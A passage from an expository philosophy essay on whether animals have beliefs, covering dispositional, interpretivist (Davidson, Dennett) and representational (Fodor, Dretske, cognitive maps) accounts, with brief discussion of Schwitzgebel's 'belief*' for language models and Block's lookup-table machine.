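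*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), which criticises Schwitzgebel's account, identifies in-between beliefs as his main argument for it. Such beliefs fit the account naturally, but they don't refute representationalism. A representationalist can say that Fido can't always access his record of the bone, or that Geraldine has two conflicting records. In 2002 Schwitzgebel offered his account as a complement to theories of inner representation.

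Schwitzgebel's appeal to feelings also lets him explain the super-spartans and the Weather Watchers, who seemed to have states of mind that their behaviour couldn't show. He says that they still have the experiences and make the inferences typical of believers, and that they have excuses for not acting. The Weather Watchers' excuse, for example, is that they can't act. Glock's principle doesn't allow this answer. The drawback of Schwitzgebel's answer is that part of what makes it true that Fido believes something may now be a feeling that observers have to infer.

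### Studying animals

Andrews and Radenovic use dispositional accounts of belief against the argument that animals have no beliefs because they have no language. One version says that a belief is a representation, that a representation needs a medium, and that only language is rich enough to be the medium of belief. Andrews and Radenovic doubt that language is the only possible medium, but their main objection is that belief may not be representation at all. If a dog's belief about a bone is a pattern of dispositions, there is no special problem about its medium.

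Dispositionalists give several reasons for doubting representationalism. Comparing a belief to a sentence in the head doesn't explain what the belief means, because what gives sentences their meaning is itself unsettled. If beliefs were sentences that the mind handled by logical rules, people should also reason better than they do. And there may be no single kind of physical state that corresponds to everything we call belief. These are reasons to look for another account, but representationalists have possible answers to each. For instance, a brain could store sentences and still make mistakes with them.

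They think researchers should first find out how members of a species typically behave in their natural environment, because the stereotype for a belief will differ from one species to another. Someone who knows only people might wrongly expect a dog to show surprise the way a person does. They also expect organisms to vary in complexity, with no sharp line between those that have beliefs and those that don't.

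Andrews and Radenovic apply this view to research on whether chimpanzees understand what others believe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others suggested the usual test in 1978. A chimpanzee sees someone move a banana from one box to another while the person who wants it is away. If the chimpanzee expects that person to look in the first box, it seems to understand that he has a false belief. Andrews and Radenovic think this research wrongly treats beliefs as representations and looks for animals that understand them that way. They would rather ask whether chimpanzees notice one another's patterns of behaviour and emotion.

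They suggest borrowing methods from the study of animal personality, in which keepers rate individual chimpanzees or orangutans on a list of adjectives, using a seven-point scale. To study beliefs, they would rather ask people who know the animals in the wild. Once researchers knew what chimpanzees typically believe and how they show it, they could test whether other chimpanzees recognise those patterns.

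This is sensible advice, but the false-belief test may still be sound. A tendency to look where the banana used to be is part of the dispositional stereotype for believing that it is still there. A chimpanzee that expects a person to look there has therefore recognised part of the pattern, even if it has no concept of representation.

### Superficialism and belief*

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025) defends superficialism, the view that what a creature believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, and not on how its brain or program works. For behaviourists, the surface is actual and potential behaviour. On their view, even a solid block of balsa wood would have a belief if it always behaved just like a person who has that belief, though such a block could hardly exist. Schwitzgebel's own version also counts conscious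 experiences as part of the surface, although other people can't see them.

In one of his arguments, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that finds a picture of plaid dungarees on the internet. It recoils, feels disgust, refuses to buy a pair and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He thinks most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, however different its insides are from ours. And if a creature had a brain like ours but no tendency to avoid, criticise or feel disgusted by plaid dungarees, we would say it didn't believe they were hideous. A representationalist can reply that the alien must have *some* inner item that stands for the dungarees, perhaps in a format that no human brain uses.

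He also argues from the purpose of the word "belief". Suppose your friends Trina and Jordan act, feel and reason in the same way about plaid dungarees, but an unusual inner structure underlies Jordan's tendencies. If "belief" applied only to Trina, we would need another word for what they have in common, and that word would be more useful when buying either of them a birthday present. This is a good reason to have a word for the surface pattern, but psychologists may still need one for the structures beneath it.

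Schwitzgebel denies that his view is unscientific. Psychologists can study extraversion without defining it as a brain state, and he thinks they can study belief the same way. If we defined belief by the details of human brains, we would rule out beliefs in AI systems before looking at what those systems do.

He thinks researchers won't agree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. People will still want to describe what these systems are likely to do, so he introduces the term "belief*", pronounced "belief-star", for a pattern of behavioural and cognitive dispositions that need not include any experience. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked and often uses it to answer other questions where it is relevant. It should also rarely produce text that denies this or claims ignorance, commonly draw the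 obvious conclusions, and keep these tendencies unless it receives evidence against them.

In 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models generally didn't meet these conditions, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, gave the correct answer, cobalt. Newer models have replaced both models, so these lapses are poor evidence about current ones.

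The idea is easier to apply to robots that move around among people. In Schwitzgebel's example, a robot that assists a nurse has left some pills in a drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, it rolls to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. People would naturally say that the robot believed the pills were there, and this helps them predict what it will do. Schwitzgebel would say only that it believed* this, because without conscious experience it would at best be an in-between case of a believer. He expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, which would change the meaning of "belief".

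Fido might therefore have an ordinary belief about his bone, while a robot that fetched bones just as reliably had only a belief*. The difference would be whether they feel anything, which we could not establish just by watching them dig.

### Whether a disposition explains anything

We learn more from "Fido dug because he believed there was a bone there" than from "Fido dug because he was disposed to dig". The disposition explanation seems no better than the one a candidate doctor gives in a well-known joke from one of Molière's plays, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. The belief explanation rules out Fido's digging just for fun, and we can predict from it that he would stop if he saw someone take the bone away.

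Schwitzgebel points out that we say a glass breaks because it is fragile, even though its fragility isn't a separate part of the glass. So the fact that people act because of what they believe doesn't show that a belief is a hidden inner cause.

This does not explain why Fido's digging, guarding and surprise go together. A representationalist could say that a single inner record produces all three. A dispositionalist can leave the question to neuroscience, as Glock does with the vehicles of abilities, and accept different answers for people, dogs and robots.

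### What holds the pattern together

Fido is disposed to dig under the apple tree when he is hungry, to be surprised if the bone has gone, and to sneeze near pepper. The disposition to sneeze isn't part of his belief about the bone, and a dispositionalist has to explain why not. Curry argues in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (2023) that there are only two workable answers. One is that a single inner state produces all the dispositions that make up the belief. But then it would be simpler to say that the belief *is* that inner state, and the view would no longer be superficialist.

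The other explanation is that the dispositions belong together because they fit a model that people use to interpret one another. Curry thinks that Schwitzgebel has already accepted this, since a dispositional stereotype is just such a model. And if a belief is nothing more than a match with a model, there can't be beliefs without interpreters who use it. Curry compares this to nutrition. A peach would have the same chemicals in a world without digestive systems, but they wouldn't be nutrients there. Likewise, Fido would have the same dispositions in a world without interpreters, but they wouldn't add up to a belief.

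This is hard to accept for animals. Long before there were people, a wolf might have buried some meat and come back for it the next day. The wolf seems to have believed the meat was there, although nobody had a model of wolves' beliefs.

A dispositionalist can answer that our stereotypes only determine which pattern we are talking about. There were triangular rocks before there were people to decide what to call a triangle. Andrews and Radenovic similarly say that stereotypes help us sort an animal's dispositions, while the dispositions themselves are real features of the animal. Krzysztof Posłajko, whose paper prompted Curry's, also denies that dispositionalists need interpreters. Curry agrees that the dispositions are real, but thinks that only our interest in this particular set of them makes it a *belief*.

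Stalnaker's definition suggests a way to group the dispositions without interpreters. Fido's digging and his guarding of the tree both serve his desires if there is a bone under it, but his sneezing doesn't. Curry would probably object, because he complains that Marcus's similar definition is too imprecise to separate one belief from another or to deal with in-between cases. Stalnaker's definition also doesn't explain why Fido's surprise belongs with his digging, since being surprised doesn't get him the bone. A defender could add that an animal is surprised when the world isn't as it had to be for its actions to succeed. That would cover much of what Fido does, but it wouldn't settle how many of these dispositions he could lose before he stopped believing that the bone was there.

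## Beliefs as what the best interpretation of the whole creature assigns

Davidson put interpreters at the centre of his account of belief long before Curry did. He asked how someone could work out what a complete stranger means and believes, and he thought the answer would also explain what meaning and belief are. On this view, a creature believes that the cat is up the oak if the best interpretation of everything it does includes that belief. Davidson used the view to argue that dogs have no beliefs at all, even though they do many things that we can interpret.

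### Radical interpretation

A linguist who arrives among people whose language nobody has ever translated faces a task Davidson calls "radical interpretation". To find out what their sentences mean, she needs to know what they believe, and vice versa. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson escapes this circle by holding one fixed while the interpreter works out the other.

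The linguist starts with the attitude of holding a sentence true, which she can recognise before she understands a word. In Davidson's example, a man called Kurt says "Es regnet", and she can tell that he takes the sentence to be true without knowing what it means. She notes when he and his neighbours accept or reject it, and finds that they mostly accept it when it is raining near them.

Next she applies the principle of charity, assuming that most of what these people hold true is true, as far as she can judge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this into a principle of coherence, roughly that Kurt's beliefs fit together logically, and a principle of correspondence, roughly that he responds to the same features of the world as she would in his place. The linguist can then conclude that "Es regnet" is true when someone says it if and only if it is raining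 near the speaker at the time.

People can make up endless new sentences, so the linguist needs a theory with a limited number of rules for words and ways of combining them, rather than a list of translations. Davidson borrowed the theory's form from the logician Alfred Tarski. For each sentence *s* of the language L, the rules should yield a statement of the form "*s* is true in L if and only if *p*", where *p* is a sentence the linguist already understands. She looks first for logical words, such as a word that turns accepted sentences into rejected ones and so probably means "not". Then she turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which people accept at some times and not at others, and leaves sentences like "Whales are mammals" until last.

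Charity allows Kurt to be wrong sometimes. In another of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the second one stands. Your companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. You choose between a false belief and an unusual meaning by asking which makes better sense of everything else he says and does.

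An interpreter has to assign desires as well as beliefs because a single action fits many combinations of the two, as with the dog digging under the apple tree. In later work, Davidson started instead from which of two sentences a person would prefer to be true. He hoped to use decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice, to derive beliefs, desires and meanings together from these preferences.

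According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thinks charity is essential to interpretation, because nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without being guided by standards of coherence and rationality. If an interpretation made nearly all of Kurt's beliefs absurd, Davidson would say that we had misinterpreted Kurt or that Kurt had no beliefs.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave his own version in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He supposes that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asks how they determine what Karl believes, wants and means. His principle of charity credits Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have given the life he has led, so we should expect him to be wrong where his evidence would have misled us too. A further principle requires that his beliefs and desires make sense of what he does. Lewis would use these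 principles to work out Karl's beliefs and desires before turning to his language, so we could work out a dog's beliefs and desires in the same way. Lewis thought that beliefs are inner states, probably brain states, but on his account their content depends on which whole system of beliefs and desires best fits Karl's life.

### Two arguments against beliefs without language

Davidson would not deny that a person who happened to be silent had beliefs, as Roskies points out. So he needs a reason to treat a dog's behaviour differently. Apart from opacity, he has two main arguments. One is based on holism, the claim that a thought has its content only as part of a network of other thoughts. We can set it out as follows:

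1. A creature can have a belief about a tree only if it has many other beliefs about trees, including general ones.
2. Nothing that a creature without language does would justify us in crediting it with those general beliefs.
3. A creature has a belief only if its behaviour would justify an interpreter in crediting it with that belief.
4. So a creature without language has no beliefs about trees, and the same goes for every other subject.

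The general beliefs Davidson has in mind include that trees grow, need soil and water, and have leaves or needles. He doesn't think there is a fixed list, but he sees no reason to say that a dog with no such beliefs is thinking about a *tree*.

Critics have disputed each of the three premises. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the first, because he thought a creature could think about trees simply by having an inner symbol with the right causal connection to trees. Anyone who separates having a belief from giving evidence of it will reject the third. Glock accepts that thoughts come in networks, but replies that a small network is enough for simple thoughts. The dog has no language, but it expects cats to climb trees, finds that it can't follow them, and runs around trunks rather than into them. It may also wait at the bottom for something to come down. Children talk about trees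 long before they know that trees need water, so if Davidson requires too many general beliefs, he will exclude people who plainly do think about trees.

Davidson could answer that the dog's expectations may be no more than habits, and that calling them beliefs assumes what Glock has to show. To press this point he needs some account of what turns a habit into a belief. Couto (2022) says that the argument from holism is inconclusive by itself, and that its importance depends on Davidson's other argument:

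1. A creature that has any thoughts, such as desires or intentions, has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any thoughts has language.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that a creature with desires and intentions also has beliefs. The disputed claim is that it must have the *concept* of belief, which Davidson defends in *Rational Animals* by appealing to surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find none. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, and not merely startled, you must realise that your belief was false, and so have a belief about a belief. He thinks a creature that could never realise it was wrong would not take anything to be true either, and so would not believe anything.

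Davidson connects belief to language through what he calls triangulation. When a child learns the word "ball", the child and the teacher respond to the ball and to each other. The child's response has many causes, including the ball, the light from it and what happens in the child's eyes. Couto explains that, for Davidson, the child's word is about the ball because the ball is the cause that the child and the teacher share. Davidson also thinks the idea of being right or wrong about something arises only from comparing one's responses with another person's, which requires communication. In *Thought and talk* (1975) he concludes that only a creature that interprets someone else's speech can have thoughts. On this view, a dog that we can interpret still has no thoughts unless it interprets someone else's speech.

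On this view, correcting an animal's behaviour does not give it the idea of a mistake. Couto discusses young vervet monkeys, which often give the wrong alarm call and seem to improve when adults correct them. Davidson would say that the monkeys may have changed their behaviour without understanding that their earlier calls were incorrect. He compares toilet training a child or a dog to "fixing a bathtub so it will not overflow".

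### Surprise in infants and animals

Whether the argument works depends on what it means to have the concept of belief. Roskies argues that no single meaning makes it true both that having beliefs requires having this concept and that having the concept requires language.

Psychologists often say that children have the concept of belief once they pass a false-belief test like the one proposed for chimpanzees, which most do at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. So belief does not require a concept this rich. Some psychologists think that children have the concept of belief much earlier. In an experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005), infants of 15 months looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in its real place even though she had not seen anyone move it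 there. If these infants understood that she had a false belief, then the concept does not depend on much language. Other laboratories have had mixed results repeating such findings, but Roskies's objection holds either way. If the infants lack the concept, two-year-olds probably lack it too, and they still have beliefs.

The coin example suggests that Davidson may mean something weaker, that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Here Roskies relies on experiments by the psychologist Karen Wynn (1992). Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with another toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when such expectations fail. Roskies takes the infants and monkeys to be surprised, and concludes that surprise doesn't require language.

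By surprise, Davidson meant realising that one was wrong, but a baby might look longer at a scene just because it doesn't match what the baby was keeping track of. If Davidson insists on that realisation, though, he has to explain why belief requires it, and Roskies finds no good argument for this in his work. She adds that a creature could hardly have beliefs about its own beliefs unless it could already believe things, which suggests that simple beliefs come first. This requirement seems to me the weakest point in Davidson's case, and it would remain weak even if every experiment with infants were flawed.

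Roskies also considers a meaning between these two, the ability to credit others with states of mind. Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) found that low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see. If this behaviour is enough to show the ability, the ability does not need language. The ability might instead require crediting others with *beliefs*, and the evidence that animals do this was less clear when Roskies wrote. A year later, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) reported that apes looked towards the place where a person with a false belief was about to search. Davidson would still have to explain why an animal that lacks this ability has no beliefs of its own.

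Roskies thinks triangulation doesn't fill the gap. Two animals can respond to the same object and to each other without speaking. And to compare its responses with a teacher's, a child must already treat the teacher as part of the outside world, so the comparison can't be the source of the child's idea of an outside world. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig likewise finds that triangulation helps very little to explain how our thoughts come to be about particular things.

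Research on how animals keep track of objects also supports this view. Rakoczy (2010), in *From Thought to Language to Thought*, says that all thinking requires some sense that things persist when nobody perceives them. Infants start to search behind screens for hidden objects at about eight months, and cats, dogs and monkeys can do this too. By 18 months, infants also succeed when an experimenter hides an object in a small container and moves it through two larger ones. They search each place in turn, as if reasoning that an object missing from one must be in another. Great apes pass this test as well. These findings show that a dog can treat the cat as still being somewhere after losing sight of it, though they don't show that the dog has the concept of truth.

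Rakoczy objects that lingualism, the view that thought requires language, leaves no room for anything between iron rusting in damp air and an adult reasoning. Davidson acknowledged the difficulty, writing that we lack a good vocabulary for the steps between having no thought and having thought.

In a published commentary, Pompe-Alama (2015) agrees with Roskies and suggests why philosophers overrate language. When we notice ourselves thinking, we often notice inner speech, so we suppose that thinking consists of it. She also points out that we sometimes trust people's actions over their words. If your neighbour says he is saving for a holiday but you see him walk into the casino where he usually loses money, you will probably go by what he does. She recommends studying the brain processes that produce thought.

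Roskies replies that Davidson's argument is about interpretation and doesn't depend on inner speech. She also doubts that brain scans could settle the matter, because any activity in language areas while people think might be a by-product of thinking, and a scan that showed no such activity might have missed it.

Couto tries to defend Davidson by reading him as a sceptic who held only that we could never confirm that dogs have thoughts, not that they have none. On this reading, it may be useful to say that Fido believes his owner is home, but this doesn't show that he literally believes it. This conclusion is more modest, but it fits badly with interpretivism. If having a belief just is being correctly interpretable as having it, there shouldn't be a further fact about what Fido believes that is hidden from every possible interpreter.

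### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett kept the idea that believers are creatures we can interpret, but dropped the requirement that they be interpreters themselves. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as it was designed or evolved to, as we do when we set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

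For Dennett, a believer is just a system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance. We could "predict" that a lectern will stay put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but we could have predicted that from its weight. Whereas if we know that a dog wants the cat and thinks the cat is up the oak, we can predict that it will run to the oak, and we would have no idea how to predict this from its nerves.

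A being that predicted everything from physics alone would miss the pattern people use to predict each other's behaviour. Dennett imagines a Martian with this ability watching a woman answer the telephone. She tells her husband to pick up some wine and drive carefully, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict the same thing, but only by calculating the paths of countless particles. The human's success will look like a miracle to the Martian unless it sees the pattern the human used.

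In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts such a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data. For example, a picture might be made of rows of dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white dots, and so on. Stating that rule is shorter than listing the colour of every dot. If one dot in a hundred is changed at random, the rule plus a list of exceptions is still shorter than the full list. If half the dots are changed at random, the rule no longer shortens the description, and the pattern has gone.

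On this account, a belief belongs to a pattern of the same sort. "It wants the cat and thinks the cat is up the oak" is a short description that predicts much of a dog's behaviour, with some exceptions. Dennett can therefore call beliefs real without looking for a separate item in the brain for each one. He doesn't rule out such items. He thinks that once the intentional stance works for something, we may have good reason to interpret some of its inner states as representations, but that the thing is a believer because the stance works, whatever we find inside it.

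Dennett therefore counts many more things as believers than Davidson does. Dogs qualify easily, and he is even willing to credit a thermostat with very minimal beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. He sees no sharp line between simple devices and real believers. On his view, there would also be some reason to credit Davidson's heat-seeking missile with a belief about the plane, though people who know its design can often predict its behaviour without the intentional stance. Critics think this sets too low a standard for belief. Dennett can reply that a thermostat's beliefs, if we call them that, are so few and so loosely connected with the world that it matters little whether it has them.

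### Where Glock and the interpretivists part

Glock, Davidson and Dennett agree that the dog's thought is not an item inside it with the content "the cat is up the oak". Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but he thought that what a person believes depends on how their attitudes and actions fit together, not on what is written in their brain. The three first disagree about how much an observer needs to see before attributing a thought.

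Suppose you see a cat you don't know stalking a blackbird, like the cat in Wittgenstein's example. On Glock's view, the cat is showing you what it intends, and you don't need a theory of everything else it believes and wants. For an interpretivist, what you saw is evidence for one part of a larger interpretation, and the cat's other behaviour could count against it. The two views are closer in practice, since Glock accepts that thoughts need some network, and you would change your mind if the cat walked past the bird to a bowl of food. But Glock could treat this as learning that the cat's behaviour didn't express what it seemed to, whereas Davidson would treat it as revising a theory to fit new data.

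Davidson and Dennett differ more clearly about how rational the animal must be. Davidson applies his principle of charity to the whole creature, so if much of its behaviour makes no sense, he has less reason to credit it with any beliefs. Dennett also assumes rationality but allows exceptions. He often uses the example of a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check the nest. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again. In his telling, she does this forty times. The intentional stance predicts her normal behaviour but not this repetition. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who did the original experiments, also found wasps that soon stopped checking.

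Glock can take each ability separately. A dog might respond flexibly to changes when it hunts but rigidly when it circles before lying down, and its failures in circling needn't cast doubt on what it thinks when hunting. Similarly, Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that we can often make "patchy sense" of what animals do, and that an animal can have reasons for acting even if those reasons are bound to certain contexts. If she is right, the best interpretation of a dog may cover only parts of its life, and an interpretivist who requires all of its behaviour to fit a rational pattern will miss real thoughts.

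Finally, Glock and the interpretivists disagree about whether the dog's having a thought depends on interpreters. For Glock, it depends only on what the dog can do, so he can say that a wolf that buried its meat before there were people had thoughts too. This wolf is a problem for the strict version of interpretivism that Roskies describes, on which nothing has content unless someone interprets it. Most interpretivists can reply that the wolf only had to be *interpretable*, as Dennett can, since the patterns he describes were there before anyone noticed them.

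Even then, there may be more than one best interpretation. Dennett allows that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which is right. Davidson compares rival interpretations to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. This comparison works only if we can convert one interpretation into the other. We can't do that if one observer says that the dog wants to catch the cat and the other says that it only wants to chase it. We would have to see what the dog does when the cat stops running, and if that didn't settle the question, an interpretivist would have to say that the dog has no definite desire of either kind. Glock could accept this too, since on his principle two thoughts differ only if the dog could show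 the difference in its behaviour.

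## Thoughts as inner representations

Malcolm's dog ran to the oak because it mistakenly thought the cat was there. Representationalists say that something in the dog's brain stands for the cat. They use this to explain how the thought could cause the run, how it could be mistaken, and why a creature that can think one thing can usually think certain related things. Andrews and Radenovic argue against this view of belief, but say that people who study animal cognition widely accept it.

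### Fodor's language of thought

Jerry Fodor set out the best-known version of the view that thoughts are inner representations in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that a creature that believes something has a sentence in its brain with that meaning, and the sentence plays the role of a belief. If the creature wants the same thing to be true, the same sentence plays the role of a desire. A dog can have these sentences too, because they aren't in English or any other public language. They count as sentences because they are made of symbols, and their meaning depends on what the symbols mean and how they are arranged.

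Fodor models his account of how such sentences cause behaviour on computers. Suppose a computer stores "The cat is up the oak or the cat is up the maple" and "It is not the case that the cat is up the maple". Its programmer has given it a rule that if it stores something of the form "P or Q", and also "It is not the case that Q", it adds P. So it adds "The cat is up the oak". The computer only matched shapes, but it reached the conclusion a sensible person would. If brains work like this, a dog's thoughts can be physical causes of its movements and still follow from one another in ways that make sense. Malcolm feared that a complete theory of an animal's nerves would leave its thoughts no role in causing its behaviour. Fodor can answer that some of the nerve activity in the theory would *be* the animal's thoughts.

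Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn added another argument in 1988. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a feature of thought that philosophers call systematicity. This would be a coincidence if each thought were a single state without parts. But if the thought consists of symbols for John, Mary and loving, anyone who has the symbols can rearrange them.

Some animals seem able to recombine the parts of their thoughts. The primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth and their colleagues hid loudspeakers near wild baboons in Botswana and played the threat calls of one familiar female, followed by the screams of another. The listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when a low-ranking female seemed to be threatening a high-ranking one than when the roles were reversed. So they apparently distinguish "A is threatening B" from "B is threatening A".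 Vervet monkeys' responses to predators are simpler. Camp (2021) describes them as a set of inner states, each linking one type of predator to one type of action. She finds some system in this, but it is "quite thin", because each state is an independent unit with no parts the monkey could recombine.

Glock could say that abilities also come in groups. A baboon that can recognise A threatening B can also recognise B threatening A, just as someone who can drive from Leeds to York can usually drive back. Fodor would ask why these abilities go together, and he can explain it with his symbols. His argument is the best the representationalists have, because it starts from a pattern in behaviour and offers a mechanism that would produce it. But Glock can treat that mechanism as the vehicle of the baboon's abilities, as he does with the dog's.

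Fodor also has to explain the chess computer that brings its queen out early although nothing in its program represents doing so. He held that a thought can cause something only if the creature explicitly represents its content. So he would say that the computer doesn't think it should bring its queen out early, and that its opponent has noticed a side effect of the strategies it does store. This is plausible for the computer but less so for people. Most people believe that no mouse is heavier than a piano, though they have probably never considered it. Fodor can say that they would quickly infer it from sentences they do store. But then having a great many beliefs amounts to tending to infer them, which is much closer to what dispositionalists say.

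### How a representation can be wrong

Dretske first tried to explain representation in terms of information. He held that a state *s* carries the information that *p* if and only if, given certain background conditions, the probability of *p* given *s* is 1 (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026). If a dog's brain enters a certain state only when a cat is nearby, for example, that state carries the information that a cat is nearby.

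On this definition nothing can carry false information, because the probability would then be less than 1. To allow for mistakes, Dretske proposed that a state gets its content while the animal is learning, when it occurs only in the presence of cats, and keeps this content later, when a squirrel sets it off. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. And if a squirrel appearing during the learning period would have set off the state, the state never carried information about cats alone.

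Fodor's own solution was that some causes of a thought depend on others. In his example, zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted to look like zebras. But the mules have this effect only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still have it if painted mules didn't. So the thought is about zebras, and a person who thinks "zebra" on seeing a painted mule is wrong.

Dretske later relied on biological function, as in his account of the bacterium, and used learning to explain how content could affect behaviour. In one example, a bird eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick. Afterwards it avoids butterflies that look like the monarch, including the viceroy, which is good to eat. Some state of the bird's brain indicates the butterfly's appearance, and the illness connected this state to avoidance *because* of what the state indicates. The state's content therefore helps to explain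 why the bird flies away, whereas a book's content does not help to explain how the book holds a door open.

This is a good account of how a physical state can be wrong. But it is a weaker argument for representationalism than systematicity is, because people who say the dog is wrong about the cat already know what its mistake is. They need a theory of mistaken brain states only if they think the dog's mistake consists in having such a state.

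### Maps

Seating charts, like sentences, have parts that can be rearranged, as Camp (2018) points out in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*. Anyone who can make a chart with Ann to the left of Ben can also make one with Ben to the left of Ann, and a few name cards can be arranged into a great many charts. The positions of the cards show who sits where, without a subject or a verb. Camp argues that maps in general work differently from sentences.

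A map of the dog's garden might show an oak 30 metres east of the kennel and a maple 40 metres north of the oak. The dog has only ever walked from the kennel to the maple by way of the oak, a distance of 70 metres. But the positions on the map also determine the maple's direction from the kennel and its direct distance, which is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. A dog that could use such a map could take the short cut the first time it needed to.

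The map could also have a marker for the cat, placed at the oak. If the dog sees the cat cross to the maple, moving this one marker updates everything the map shows about the cat's position, including its distance from the kennel (now 50 metres instead of 30) and from the oak (now 40 metres). With a list of sentences, the dog would have to replace or recalculate each distance. However, a simple map like this can't show that the cat is in one of the two trees without showing which, or that all cats climb trees. A creature that thought only in such maps would be good at finding its way but unable to have some thoughts that sentences can express.

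The American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have "cognitive maps". *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*, a post on the blog Mapping as Process, describes his distinction between narrow "strip maps", which cover little more than a route, and comprehensive ones. A rat with either kind can find its food, and they lead to different behaviour only when something in the maze changes. In one experiment, Tolman and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and opened 18 others that spread out like rays. The most popular, which 36 per cent of the rats chose, led almost straight to where the food had been. But there was a lamp near the food during training, so the rats may have steered by that instead. Better evidence came in 1971, when John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the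 animal is in a particular place.

Camp's 2018 essay is about maps on paper and sets aside the question of how minds work. But if animals think with maps, Fodor's argument from systematicity doesn't show that they think in sentences. It might still show that they have inner representations of some kind.

### Block's machine

All of these arguments start from what animals can do. Ned Block argues that two systems could be able to do exactly the same things even though only one has a mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he considers the view that intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He speaks of a capacity, not just a disposition, so that paralysed people and people who pretend to be stupid still count as intelligent. This makes his argument relevant to Glock as well as to Ryle.

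Block imagines an hour-long typed conversation in which two parties take turns typing one sentence each. The number of such conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers writes down every one in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them all in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, continuing in this way until the hour ends.

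The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't learn anything about his own ability from them.

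Block claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their brains worked differently. His argument therefore gives representationalists limited support, since it doesn't show that thinking requires inner sentences or maps, and the machine itself is full of stored sentences.

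One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and he thinks a merely possible counterexample can refute that. Glock can't easily dismiss this answer, because he also presents his principle as part of the concept of thinking. Dennett can dismiss it more easily, by saying that the intentional stance is for explaining things that could actually exist.

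Someone might object that an intelligent system must not rely on such enormous searches, which would exclude the machine. Block replies that this is a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion. Another objection is that the machine can't respond after the hour is over. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for a longer conversation, and that people can't talk forever either.

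Glock could instead deny that the machine does what a speaker does, because it recites lines that other people wrote for every occasion. We could learn this fact about its history without any theory of its inner representations. Glock could then keep representations out of his account of thought, but he would have to admit that the machine's present abilities are not enough for thought.

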